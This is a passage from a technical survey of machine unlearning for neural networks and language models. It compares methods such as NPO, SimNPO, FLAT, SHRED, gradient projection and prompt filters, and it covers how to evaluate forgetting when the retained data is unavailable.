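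rise in retained loss ≤ g·δ + (β/2)‖δ‖²

Someone with the retained data can compute g and choose an update that makes the first term zero or negative. If we know only that g is no longer than some limit G, we have to assume the worst direction, and the bound becomes

G‖δ‖ + (β/2)‖δ‖²

This depends only on the size of the update.

If training reached an exact minimum, we can use the gradient identity to compute g from the forget data. In the one-number model, g is 2 at w = 1. If the retained data have a total stiffness of k, moving w by δ changes the retained loss by exactly 2δ + kδ²/2. Without a limit on k, we cannot guarantee that any move is safe, since even δ = −0.01 raises the retained loss if k is above 400. If we know that k is at most 4, lowering w by up to 1 cannot raise the retained loss.

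That leaves room for some suppression. Suppose we want to double the forget example's loss from 2 to 4. The nearest value of w that does this is 0.17, a move of −0.83. This move lowers the retained loss from 2 to 0.69 with set A and from 0.5 to 0.22 with set B. So if we also assume a limit on the curvature, a forget-only unlearner can guarantee suppression without raising the retained loss, even though it misses both retraining targets.

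### Why the bound is too loose for neural networks

Suppose a language model has a billion parameters and unlearning changes each of them by 0.0001, so the update has a length of about 3.2. With G = 1 and β = 100, the bound on the rise in average loss per token is about 503. A model that guesses uniformly among 128,000 tokens has a loss of 11.8, so this bound is useless. The bound guarantees a rise of at most 0.1 only if the update is no longer than about 0.036, or about a millionth per parameter.

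The bound is loose because β describes the sharpest direction, while most directions may be nearly flat. If a thousand directions had a curvature of 100 and the rest had none, an update of length 3.2 in a random direction would have an average curvature term of 0.0005 instead of 500. But unlearning updates follow the forget gradient, and the forget data alone don't show how closely that gradient lines up with the sharp directions of the retained loss.

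We don't know the constants for a real network either. β has to hold everywhere along the update, and measuring it requires the retained data. Networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, may have no finite β.

The gradient identity is also unreliable here. It implies a cosine of −1 between the forget and retained gradients. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, however, Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a positive cosine in every setting they measured. The cosine was small when they removed whole classes of images, and large when they removed random images or facts about fictitious authors. When the cosine is positive, even a tiny step of ascent on the forget loss raises the retained loss.

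Finally, the bound applies to the average retained loss, which can rise by only 0.1 even when the loss on 1% of the examples rises by 10.

### Steering around the retained gradients

The first term of the bound is zero if the update is orthogonal to the retained gradient. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (GU; Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to individual retained examples. At each step, it computes gradients for a small batch of retained examples and removes the part of the forget gradient that lies in their span. It measures angles using the optimizer's scaling of each parameter, and adds an ordinary step that lowers the retained loss.

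The projected part of a step of length s can then raise the retained loss by at most (β/2)s². Splitting an update into ten equal steps cuts the total bound to a tenth, provided the retained gradients are recomputed at each step.

Zhou and colleagues added the projection to existing unlearning methods and tested it on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictitious authors. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model reproduces a text more easily. In one test, they used SimNPO to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget 10% of the authors.

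| Model | Extraction strength, retained authors | Extraction strength, forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| SimNPO with projection | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The projection didn't always help. With NPO on a three-billion-parameter model forgetting 5% of the authors, it lowered extraction strength on the retained authors from 0.145 to 0.133. In the experiment on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, adding the projection to NPO raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.2% to 55.2%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. But accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose, from 34.6% to 36.7%, so the model had forgotten less.

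Cai and colleagues apply the same idea in ROSU, a min-max unlearning method that first perturbs the model to raise the forget loss and then works out how to lower the retained loss from there. A perturbation of length ρ along the forget gradient raises the retained loss by about ρ‖g‖cos θ, where g is the retained gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. ROSU removes the component of the perturbation along g. If β bounds the curvature of the retained loss, that loss then changes by at most (β/2)ρ², but the forget loss rises only sin θ times as fast. With ρ = 0.01, ‖g‖ = 1, cos θ = 0.8 and β = 10, the change in retained loss falls from about 0.008 to at most 0.0005, and the perturbation keeps 60% of its effect on the forget loss.

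Cai and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-100 and compared each resulting model's accuracy with the retrained model's. The differences on retained, forgotten and test images added up to 0.67 percentage points for ROSU, 25.86 for GU and 164.31 for plain ascent. ROSU still differed from retraining under membership inference, which classified 41.37% of the forgotten images as unseen after ROSU and 47.39% after retraining.

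ROSU also takes corrective steps on the retained data. When Cai and colleagues left these out, the forgetting steps damaged retained performance in every setting, even though each step had no first-order effect on it. The effects of curvature and of errors in the estimated gradients evidently add up over many steps.

### Protecting the representations of other text

In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) protect a language model's internal representations instead of its loss. They insert a matrix into each of several middle layers. Each matrix starts as the identity, so at first it changes nothing.

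Let the columns of H be one layer's representations of the tokens in some text to protect. An update E to that layer's matrix leaves them unchanged if EH = 0. Because an exact solution may not exist, Wang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ and allow changes only along those with eigenvalues below a threshold γ, where the protected representations have small components. The total change in these representations is then at most √γ‖E‖, which is 0.1 when γ = 0.01 and ‖E‖ = 1.

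This bound needs no smoothness constant, and anyone who has the text can compute it. But it covers only that text, and only its representations at one layer. Later layers may amplify the change. The threshold also limits forgetting, because the update can't change forget representations that lie entirely in the protected directions.

The protected text doesn't have to be the retained data. For TOFU, Wang and colleagues used questions about the remaining authors plus WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For WMDP they used WikiText alone, which is closer to the situation of someone who has downloaded a finished model.

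- On TOFU, after Phi-1.5B forgot 1% of the authors, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.953 to 0.318 for those authors, but only from 0.929 to 0.923 for the others.
- On WMDP, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.5% to 35.4%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 60.8% to 48.7%.
- Yi-34B lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but still answered 45.2% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, down from 75.3%.

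The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but Zephyr's loss of 12 points shows that protecting performance on encyclopedia text can leave much other behaviour unprotected. Wang and colleagues also reduced the number of WikiText examples in a TOFU test. Retained performance held up at first and then deteriorated, but the overlap on the forgotten authors hardly changed, so checking only the forget data would not have revealed the damage.

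### Moving back towards the original model

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, repair damage after it has happened. They call a change recoverable drift if reversing it doesn't bring back the forgotten knowledge. Their method, PTP-U, has four steps:

1. For each fact, measure how much more probable its answer is after the relevant question than after a similar question without the connection. Set a limit that requires this ratio to at least halve.
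2. Edit a few layers until every fact is within its limit.
3. On anchor texts, which don't concern the forgotten facts, train the edited model towards a mixture of its own outputs and the original model's.
4. Accept a change only if every limit still holds and the KL divergence from the original model on the anchors has fallen.

In the one-number example, moving w only as far as 0.17 followed the same principle of forgetting enough while changing as little as possible.

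On Llama 3.1 8B, the edits reduced MMLU accuracy from 68.4% to 57.9%, and recovery raised it to 63.8%, reversing a little over half of the loss. Accuracy on WMDP stayed at about 29%. When Chen and colleagues removed the forgetting limits from the recovery stage, MMLU accuracy reached 64.8%, but WMDP accuracy rose to 44.6%.

PTP-U matches the original model's outputs on anchor texts, so it needs no labels or gradients from the retained data. It guarantees only that each accepted change reduces the measured drift on those texts, and the final drift may be well above the minimum. Recovery also targets the original model rather than the retrained one, so if retraining would change some retained behaviour, as it does in the one-number model, recovery works against that change.

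### What survives without retained data

| Approach | Source | Data needed | What the guarantee covers | If retained data are absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small update | Basic bound | None, but limits on the gradient and curvature | Average retained loss | Survives, but is usually useless for networks |
| Gradient projection | Zhou and colleagues | Retained batches at every step | Loss on the sampled examples, to first order | Needs proxy gradients |
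| Orthogonal perturbation | Cai and colleagues | Retained batches at every step | Retained loss after one perturbation | Needs proxy gradients |
| Null-space projection | Wang and colleagues | Text to protect | One layer's representations of that text | Works, but only protects the chosen text |
| Recovery under limits | Chen and colleagues | Original model and anchor texts | Measured drift on the anchors | Works, but only checks the chosen anchors |

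Only the first approach uses only the forget data. The others depend on a proxy for the retained data, which can look good and still give weak protection. If the proxy's gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with the true retained gradient, an update orthogonal to the proxy's gradient can still cause up to √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44%, of the first-order damage possible without projection. At a cosine of 0.99, the figure is about 14%. Computing the cosine requires the true gradient, so someone without the retained data can't tell which figure applies.

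### The same loss can hide different outputs

Even a tight bound on the retained loss would not fully determine the model's outputs. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on each of ten questions, and another gives it 0.95 on nine of them and 0.17 on the tenth. Both models have an average loss of 0.223, but the second will usually get the tenth question wrong.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, saw this happen on forget data when they suppressed some images and then used gradient projection to restore accuracy on similar retained ones. The projection held the average forget loss steady, but accuracy on the forget images kept rising. The loss had fallen on images close to the retained ones and risen on the others. They reduced the problem by also penalizing changes in the whole distribution of losses, but their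 method needs both the similar retained images and the rest of the retained data.

*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) compared unlearned models with retrained ones on MNIST. Even when an unlearned model had the same forget loss as the retrained model, its output probabilities and accuracy on the forgotten digit could be very different from the retrained model's.

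For linear regression, they derive the difference exactly. Suppose the unlearner minimizes the total retained loss minus ρ times the total forget loss. The difference from the retrained model's outputs on any inputs X_a is then

ρK_af(I − ρK_ff)⁻¹e, with K_af = X_a H_r⁻¹X_fᵀ and K_ff = X_f H_r⁻¹X_fᵀ

Here X_f contains the forget inputs, H_r is the retained Hessian and e contains the retrained model's errors on the forget examples. The matrix K_ff, the forget self-leverage, is large when the retained data do little to constrain the model's outputs on the forget examples. K_af describes how changes aimed at the forget examples affect the model's outputs on other inputs.

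In the one-number model, both matrices reduce to 1/k. With ρ = 0.5, the unlearned model ends 4 away from the retraining target for set A but 0.36 away for set B. A developer with a stored Hessian could calculate such differences before unlearning, but a forget-only unlearner can't compute H_r.

A limit on the KL divergence between two models' outputs directly bounds how much their behaviour can differ. If the divergence on some input is at most 0.02, no output's probability can differ by more than 0.1. But Chen and colleagues can measure the divergence only on their anchors.

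### Damage close to the forget data

Average error on the retained data is least informative about the examples that unlearning damages most. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared unlearned and retrained models one example at a time. They prove that, after gradient ascent on one example in linear regression, the extra squared error on a retained example is roughly proportional to the square of its inner product with the forgotten one. For inputs of equal length, a retained example with a cosine of 0.9 therefore has about 81 times as much extra error as one with a cosine of 0.1.

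The same pattern appeared in a network trained on MNIST. After the network unlearned the digit 9 through gradient ascent or random labels, the digits whose representations were closest to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to a retrained network.

Training on the retained data at the same time doesn't fully solve this. Dolgova and Stich analysed linear classifiers with at least as many parameters as examples. They found that combining random labels on the forget data with training on all the retained data restores the retrained model's outputs on the retained examples, but not on new inputs that resemble the forget data. A guarantee of no change on the retained set would therefore not protect these inputs.

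They attribute the error to the random labels, which pull the model away from what a retrained model would predict on the forget examples. They instead train a small network on the retained examples nearest to the forget data and use its predictions as labels. On CIFAR-100, this brought the unlearned model much closer to the retrained one when they deleted part of a class. However, the method requires retained examples, which a forget-only unlearner does not have.

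Restricting an update to the parameters that matter most for the forget data can still damage retained behaviour. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that retained examples similar to the forget data may rely on the same parameters, and that overall accuracy may not reveal the damage. Its remedy, which also scores each parameter's importance for the retained data, reduced the damage in eleven experimental settings.

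An unlearned language model can fail to answer a harmless question when the prompt also mentions the removed subject. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. One model had been unlearned with RMU, a method that pushes the internal representations of forget text towards a random target. It correctly answered "chlorophyll", but produced gibberish when the question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity.

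Ling and colleagues measured the effect by placing a hazardous WMDP question before each MMLU question and scoring only the second answer.

| Method | MMLU alone | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 57.5% | 24.6% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 43.0% |

Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so the RMU models had lost nearly all of this ability even though their ordinary MMLU scores still looked good. The preceding question may lower any model's score, but RA² scored higher, so at least 13.6 points of RMU's loss were avoidable.

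Unlike RMU, RA² moves the representations of forget text towards those of retained text. It collects representative points, called anchors, from the model's representations of retained text and pulls each forget token's representation towards a weighted average of the nearest anchors. It also trains a higher layer to keep its original representations of retained text. Later layers therefore receive inputs close to what they normally process, even when a harmless question activates features linked to the removed subject.

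Without retained text, the anchors would have to come from proxy text. A random sample of general text may contain little that is close to the removed subject, but an unlearner can measure how similar candidate texts are to the forget data and include harmless text from nearby subjects.

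## How well do language models forget when trained only on forget text?

Gradient ascent makes its largest updates on text the model has already forgotten, and most unlearning methods for language models rely on retained text to limit the damage. Without retained text, the training objective has to limit how much the model changes. It can shrink the updates as the model forgets, or specify what the model should predict instead.

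### Weakening the push

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training chatbots on human preferences. The original method takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats each forget answer as the rejected one in a pair and leaves out the preferred one.

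Let r be the probability of a forget answer under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model, which serves as the reference. The NPO loss is the average over the forget answers of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the unlearner chooses. This loss can't fall below zero, whereas ascent has no limit. Its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by

W = 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

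At the start r is 1, so the weight W is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, W falls to 0.02 once the answer is 100 times less likely than it was at the start. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.77 at that point, so a small β gives little protection.

Suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers the log probability of an answer by 1, so that it falls by 100 in 100 steps. If the NPO weight with β = 1 scales each step, the log probability falls by about 3 in the first ten steps and by only 5.3 in 100. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar contrast for logistic regression with nearly orthogonal forget examples. Under ascent, the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, but under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. NPO therefore slows the divergence but doesn't end it, so developers must still decide when to stop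 training.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO with Llama 2 7B on the TOFU questions about fictitious authors. They used a statistical test for differences between the unlearned model and a retrained one, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with a loss on retained text passed while preserving most of the model's usefulness.

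Surprisingly, the retained text also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it helps the model keep the form of its answers and so give fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Their comparison somewhat overstates how well every method forgets, because they report each one at the point in training where it forgot best, and finding that point requires a retrained model.

NPO without retained text does much worse over many requests. *FIT to Forget* (2026) applied 300 successive requests to Llama 2 7B. After NPO, the model's accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was 36.6%, compared with 47.3% for the reference model trained on the retained data. Its accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, was 5.8%, compared with 27.3% for the reference model. After plain gradient ascent, accuracy was 27.0% on MMLU, which is close to guessing, and 0% on GSM8K.

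### Dropping the reference model

Because r starts at 1 for every answer, NPO at first pushes equally hard on answers the model knows well and answers it barely knows. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trace much of its early damage to this. Their variant, SimNPO, replaces the ratio r with q, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In its basic form the loss is (2/β) log(1 + q^β), and for an answer of n tokens the ascent gradient gets the weight

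(1/n) × 2q^β/(1 + q^β)

When β = 4, two ten-token answers with q values of 0.9 and 0.3 have weights of 0.079 and 0.0016, so the well-known answer is weighted about 50 times as heavily. NPO would start with a weight of 1 for both.

When the training also included retained text, SimNPO scored 0.99 on forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors and NPO scored 0.79. Overall utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO. But on questions about the retained authors, the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and 0.47 with NPO. Most of this loss does not show up in the overall score because that score also includes questions about real authors and world facts, on which both models did well.

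### Giving the model another answer

Neither loss tells the model what to say instead, and Fan and colleagues found that models unlearned with NPO sometimes repeated the same text over and over. FLAT, which stands for "forget data only loss adjustment", supplies an alternative. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, pair every forget prompt with a template answer, such as a refusal. The method needs no retained text and no reference model. As *GUARD* (2025) sets it out, the loss for one prompt is

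−g\*(P_e) + f\*(g\*(P_f))

where P_e is the model's probability for the template answer and P_f its probability for the forget answer. Minimizing this loss maximizes an estimate of how far apart the two kinds of answer are. The distance can be any f-divergence, a family that includes the KL divergence and total variation, and each choice brings its own functions f\* and g\*. These functions set the balance between learning the template and forgetting the original answer, so nobody has to tune it by hand. For total variation, f\* leaves its input unchanged and g\* stays between −½ and ½, so the loss is g\*(P_f) − g\*(P_e) and can't fall below −1.

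Wang, Wei and colleagues report that FLAT forgets better than earlier methods, with little loss of other abilities, on the Harry Potter books, TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. Later assessments are less favourable. *RePAIR* (2026) describes FLAT as ineffective for removing a single data point. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests unlearned models as agents, gave FLAT a high score of 0.763 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral 7B, FLAT leaked nothing, but only because every run broke down into degenerate output. On Qwen3.5 9B, 85% of runs broke down and the model still leaked some of the forget data. The template specifies the model's answers to the forget prompts, but the loss does not constrain its answers to other prompts.

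### SHRED

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) derives that constraint from the forget text itself. A sentence about a private person is mostly ordinary language, and only a few tokens carry the private facts. Those tokens tend to be the hardest for the model to predict, even after it has memorized the sentence.

Take the invented sentence "Mara Voss was born in Tromsø", and treat each word as one token.

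1. Run the original model over the sentence and record its predictions at each position. Skip the opening "Mara Voss", where low probabilities only reflect a lack of context. Suppose the model gives 0.97 to "was", 0.99 to "born", 0.94 to "in" and 0.60 to "Tromsø".
2. Select the positions with the lowest probabilities. By default SHRED takes half of them, which here means "Tromsø" and "in".
3. Build a target for every position. For "was" and "born", the target is the model's own prediction. At a selected position, remove the memorized token and rescale the rest. If the model gives 0.60 to Tromsø, 0.20 to Oslo, 0.12 to Bergen and 0.08 to everything else, the target is 0 for Tromsø, 0.50 for Oslo, 0.30 for Bergen and 0.20 for the rest.
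4. Train a copy of the model to match these targets by minimizing the KL divergence at all positions.

The example also shows a weakness of SHRED, which always selects a fixed fraction of the tokens. Here it selects "In", which carries no private information. If the fraction were a quarter, it would select only "Tromsø".

A stronger variant also removes the model's other likely guesses, up to a total probability of 0.9, to prevent paraphrases. In this example, it would also remove Oslo and Bergen.

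As written, the published loss would leave the model unchanged. It compares the copy with the target only on the tokens that remain after the removal, after rescaling both. The copy's rescaled predictions are already 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which match the target, so the loss is zero from the start. Since the models in the experiments did change, the code presumably also counts the removed token's probability. In that case, the divergence for "Tromsø" starts at −log 0.40, or 0.92, and reaches zero when the model gives Tromsø no probability.

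This gives training a definite end point, which ascent and NPO lack. In Hu and colleagues' tests on TOFU, utility stayed within 0.02 for tens of thousands of steps after convergence. But the end point differs from the retraining target, because a model that had never seen the sentence might well give Tromsø a small probability as one Norwegian town among many.

*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons to weight forget data unequally: some of it still needs more forgetting, and some of it matters more. NPO's weighting addresses the first reason, while SHRED's token selection addresses the second. Selection helped on TOFU, where lowering the probability of every memorized token gave a worse trade-off than doing so for 50% to 75% of them.

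However, low probability may not be the best guide to which tokens matter. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) select the tokens that a model can forget without raising its loss on retained text. This method beat several probability-based rules on TOFU and RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, but it can't be used without retained text.

### Results with and without retained text

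Hu and colleagues reran the main alternatives on the same benchmarks. The first number in each table cell measures how much of the forget data the model still remembers, so lower usually means more forgetting. The second measures utility. The models are Llama 3.2 1B for TOFU, Llama 2 7B for the MUSE books, Llama 3 8B for RWKU, and for Hubble an 8B model that its developers trained from scratch with planted facts. CEU (cross-entropy unlearning) is a standard baseline.

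| Method | Retained text | TOFU | MUSE books | RWKU | Hubble (YAGO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – / 0.63 | 0.594 / 0.669 | 80.1 / 63.5 | 1.000 / 0.501 |
| Retrained model | – | – / 0.61 | 0.289 / 0.745 | – | 0.119 / 0.515 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 0.181 / 0.454 | 0.030 / 0.196 | 8.1 / 24.5 | 0.394 / 0.503 |
| SHRED | No | 0.055 / 0.637 | 0.237 / 0.519 | 27.7 / 56.5 | 0.113 / 0.512 |
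| NPO | Yes | 0.294 / 0.557 | 0.250 / 0.446 | 50.6 / 60.5 | 0.964 / 0.503 |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.663 / 0.613 | 0.298 / 0.512 | 54.9 / 60.5 | 0.835 / 0.499 |
| CEU | Yes | 0.002 / 0.636 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 26.5 / 58.2 | 0.430 / 0.501 |

SHRED is the most consistent method in the table, even though three of the other methods used retained text. NPO and SimNPO barely removed the planted Hubble facts, and CEU destroyed the model's knowledge of the MUSE books. On RWKU, however, CEU did better than SHRED on both forgetting and utility.

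On TOFU, SHRED damaged some retained knowledge even though its overall utility score was higher than the retrained model's. The probability of correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74 with SHRED, while the retrained model stayed at 0.99. SHRED's overall score was higher because it did better on real authors and world facts. Hu and colleagues argue that training on the fictitious authors had displaced this knowledge and that SHRED recovered some of it. That recovery may be welcome, but it is another difference from retraining. On the MUSE news articles, SHRED's verbatim recall of the forget text was 0.202, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.208, but its score on retained knowledge was 0.389 compared with 0.550.

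Further training also recovered some of the forgotten material. Hu and colleagues trained the unlearned TOFU models on 40 of the 400 forget examples and measured the increase in the probability of the forgotten answers. It was 0.05 in the retrained model, 0.15 after SHRED, 0.47 after NPO and 0.67 after RMU, the method that scrambles internal representations. SHRED had by far the smallest increase of the three unlearning methods, but it was still three times that of the retrained model, which had not previously been trained on the forget data.

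SHRED works only on facts in the forget text. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, it lowered accuracy by only about three to five points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the forget documents containing little of the tested material. They also write that choosing the variant and the fraction of tokens takes careful testing, which is harder without retained text.

### Refusing without changing the model

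CURaTE (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) puts a filter in front of the language model and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Before any deletion requests arrive, the developer trains a small embedding model, which turns each question into a list of numbers so that questions with the same meaning lie close together. The training pairs consist of public questions, their paraphrases, and similarly worded questions with different meanings. When a deletion request arrives, the system stores its embedding. It then compares the embedding of every user prompt with the stored ones, and if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, it returns a refusal such as "I don't know".

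Bae and colleagues tested this on TOFU with Llama 2 7B and three rounds of requests, using reworded versions of the forget questions. The scores below measure how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones after the last round.

| Method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.509 | 0.973 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| NPO with retained text | 0.065 | 0.815 |
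| CURaTE | 0.043 | 0.961 |

On another benchmark, processing a round of requests took CURaTE 0.04 seconds and NPO about 249.

Across four benchmarks, the filter caught 93% of the prompts it should have refused, and 90% of its refusals were correct. When Bae and colleagues trained it without lookalike questions, only 58% of its refusals were correct. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the score on harmless questions close to the removed subject still fell from 0.70 to 0.59. The tests didn't include deliberate attempts to get around the filter.

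Bae and colleagues call their goal behavioural unlearning, which they say isn't mainly about erasing knowledge. A company that serves a model through its own website could use CURaTE to stop disclosures, but couldn't truthfully claim to have deleted anything from the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without CURaTE's filter. The system also has to keep an embedding of each request, which is derived from the material someone wanted removed.

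A filter can score very well on unlearning benchmarks. *K-Bench* also tested ECO, which alters suspect prompts and leaves the weights alone. On Mistral 7B, ECO scored 0.911, while the retrained reference scored 0.871. On both models for which *K-Bench* compares it with retraining, ECO beat every method that changes the weights. Because a method that removes nothing can outscore retraining, a high score is evidence of suppression, and of preserving other abilities as far as the benchmark tests them, but not of equivalence to retraining. Neither SHRED nor the NPO family comes with a proof of that equivalence.

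### Requests that don't match what the model knows

Benchmarks such as TOFU first teach a model the facts it must later forget, so the forget request matches the model's knowledge exactly. Real people can't see which facts about them a model has memorized, so their requests may omit some of those facts and include others the model never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both mistakes in *Confess What You Know*.

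The experiment used three groups of five questions about each of 20 TOFU authors. The model had memorized the answers in the first two groups but not in the third. The experiment then applied gradient ascent, first with a forget request containing only the first group and then with one that added the third. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers after 60 steps.

| Questions | Before | Memorized facts requested | Unknown facts added |
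|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Memorized but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other authors (retained) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unknown facts produced almost no extra forgetting but did much more damage to the model's knowledge of the retained authors. Leaving facts out is also a problem, because forgetting some facts about a person did not carry over to the rest. With the first request, the model forgot the omitted facts only about as much as facts about completely different authors, so this loss was only general damage.

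Kim and colleagues explain the extra damage by splitting the gradient. Let g_m, g_u and g_r be the average loss gradients on the memorized requested facts, the unknown requested facts and the retained data. A request of n examples contains n_m of the first kind and n_u of the second. One ascent step of size η then changes the retained loss by approximately

η[(n_m/n) g_m·g_r + (n_u/n) g_u·g_r]

The first term is the damage from forgetting what the model knows, and the second is damage with no benefit, since the model has nothing to forget. In the experiment n_m and n_u were equal, and the second term was much larger than the first throughout training. This is probably because the model has no specific memory of an unknown answer, so ascent can only make the answer less likely by weakening abilities that the model also uses for other text.

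Someone with only the model and the forget data can't compute either term, because both contain g_r. They can check how probable each requested text was before unlearning, although a model that gives a text low probability may still have learned the same fact in other words. The choice of loss also matters. NPO starts with a weight of 1 for every text, whether or not the model has learned it, so it should have the same problem at first. SimNPO gives improbable text a small weight if β is large enough. In SHRED's basic variant, removing a token that had a probability of 0.01 hardly changes the target, so a request to forget a fact the model never learned should do little harm. Kim and colleagues' experiments don't include SimNPO or SHRED, so the last two predictions remain untested.

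One remedy, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers. It prompts the model for information about a person, splits the answers into single facts, prompts the model with follow-up questions about them, and discards claims that the model doesn't repeat consistently. The method needs only the person's name, but it uses GPT-4o to organize the facts, which sends the information that someone wants removed to another company's model.

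With gradient ascent on 10% of the TOFU authors, CONFS lowered the probability of the forgotten answers from 0.990 to 0.372 and left the retained answers at 0.621. An earlier method of generating forget text from the model lowered the forgotten answers almost as far, to 0.385, but left the retained answers at 0.368. With CONFS, 54% of the forget set still concerned things the model had never learned, compared with 68% for the earlier method.

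## How can the result be checked without retained data?

A tester must check whether unlearning removed the forget data's influence and whether it changed anything else. With only the forget data and the models from before and after unlearning, the tester can't tell colliding datasets apart, and neither could the unlearner. In the one-number model, if a move from 1 to −1 passes a test for set A, where it matches retraining, it also passes for set B, where it doesn't. Tests can still expose failures, but most require knowledge of how a retrained model would behave.

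The usual measures compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget data. Forget quality, the main score for forgetting on TOFU, is the p-value of a statistical test of this comparison. Researchers can train the comparison model because the benchmark includes all the data about its fictitious authors. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that this comparison is infeasible for most language models because the training data are often inaccessible and retraining costs too much.

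*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) instead proposes statistical independence as a testable criterion. Together with a condition on the model's usefulness, it implies approximate retrain equivalence. But a tester with only the forget data cannot tell colliding datasets apart, so any check of both conditions must either use other data or fail on such datasets.

### A retrained model's own error

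Many methods treat a high loss on the forget data as success, but a retrained model can often predict a deleted example from similar ones. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) defines the deletion floor as the retrained model's expected loss on a deleted example. Despite the name, an unlearned model's loss can be below it.

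A certificate limits how far the loss can rise above the floor. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and B, the floor is Φ, and δ is 0. No outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so the expected loss is at most e^ε · Φ. The same argument applies to B minus the loss. Raising the expected loss to τ therefore requires

ε ≥ max{log(τ/Φ), log((B − Φ)/(B − τ))}

With B = 1 and a floor of 0.1, a loss of 0.5 requires an ε of at least log 5, or about 1.6, and a loss of 0.99 requires an ε of at least 4.5. So when the floor is low, a strongly suppressed model cannot have a strong certificate.

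Polat and colleagues measured floors for ridge regression models that predict the formation energies of crystals, deleting 200 records one at a time. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the deleted record to a median of 3.08 times the floor and raised the test error by 8.3%. Leaving the model unchanged and applying a Newton-style update both gave 0.93 times the floor, so a loss near the floor is not evidence that an update had any effect.

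A low floor also doesn't mean the record had little influence. A second model, with more features and a weaker penalty, had a lower floor than the first model for 132 of the 200 records, but deleting the record changed the second model's prediction more for 172 of the 200.

For ridge regression with a fixed penalty, we can calculate the floor if we also know the forget example's leverage, h, which measures how strongly the example pulls the model towards itself. The retrained model's error on that example equals the original error divided by 1 − h. In the one-number model, leverage is the forget example's share of the total stiffness, which is 1/2 with set A and 1/5 with set B. The original error of 2 therefore becomes 4 with set A or 2.5 with set B. The loss is half the squared error, so the floor is 8 or about 3.1. Without the leverage, we know only that the floor is at least the current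 loss of 2.

### What membership inference can show

A common form of membership inference trains a small classifier to tell training examples from test examples by the model's outputs, then applies it to the forget data. Training this classifier requires known training examples, which a tester with only the forget data doesn't have. It also isn't obvious what result the attack should give when unlearning has succeeded. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *The Unseen Threat*, the attack classified 77.5% of the deleted images as training images even when the model had been retrained without them.

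Random forget sets allow a better test, because a retrained model should treat their images like fresh ones from the same source. The tester can pair each forget image with each fresh image and calculate the share of pairs in which the forget image has the lower loss. With 500 images in each group, a retrained model would give a share between about 46% and 54% in 95% of cases. A share outside that range is evidence against retrain equivalence, but passing proves little because many other models would also pass. With ten images in each group, the range widens to about 24% to 76%. Requests from one person or about one subject aren't random, and comparable fresh data may not exist.

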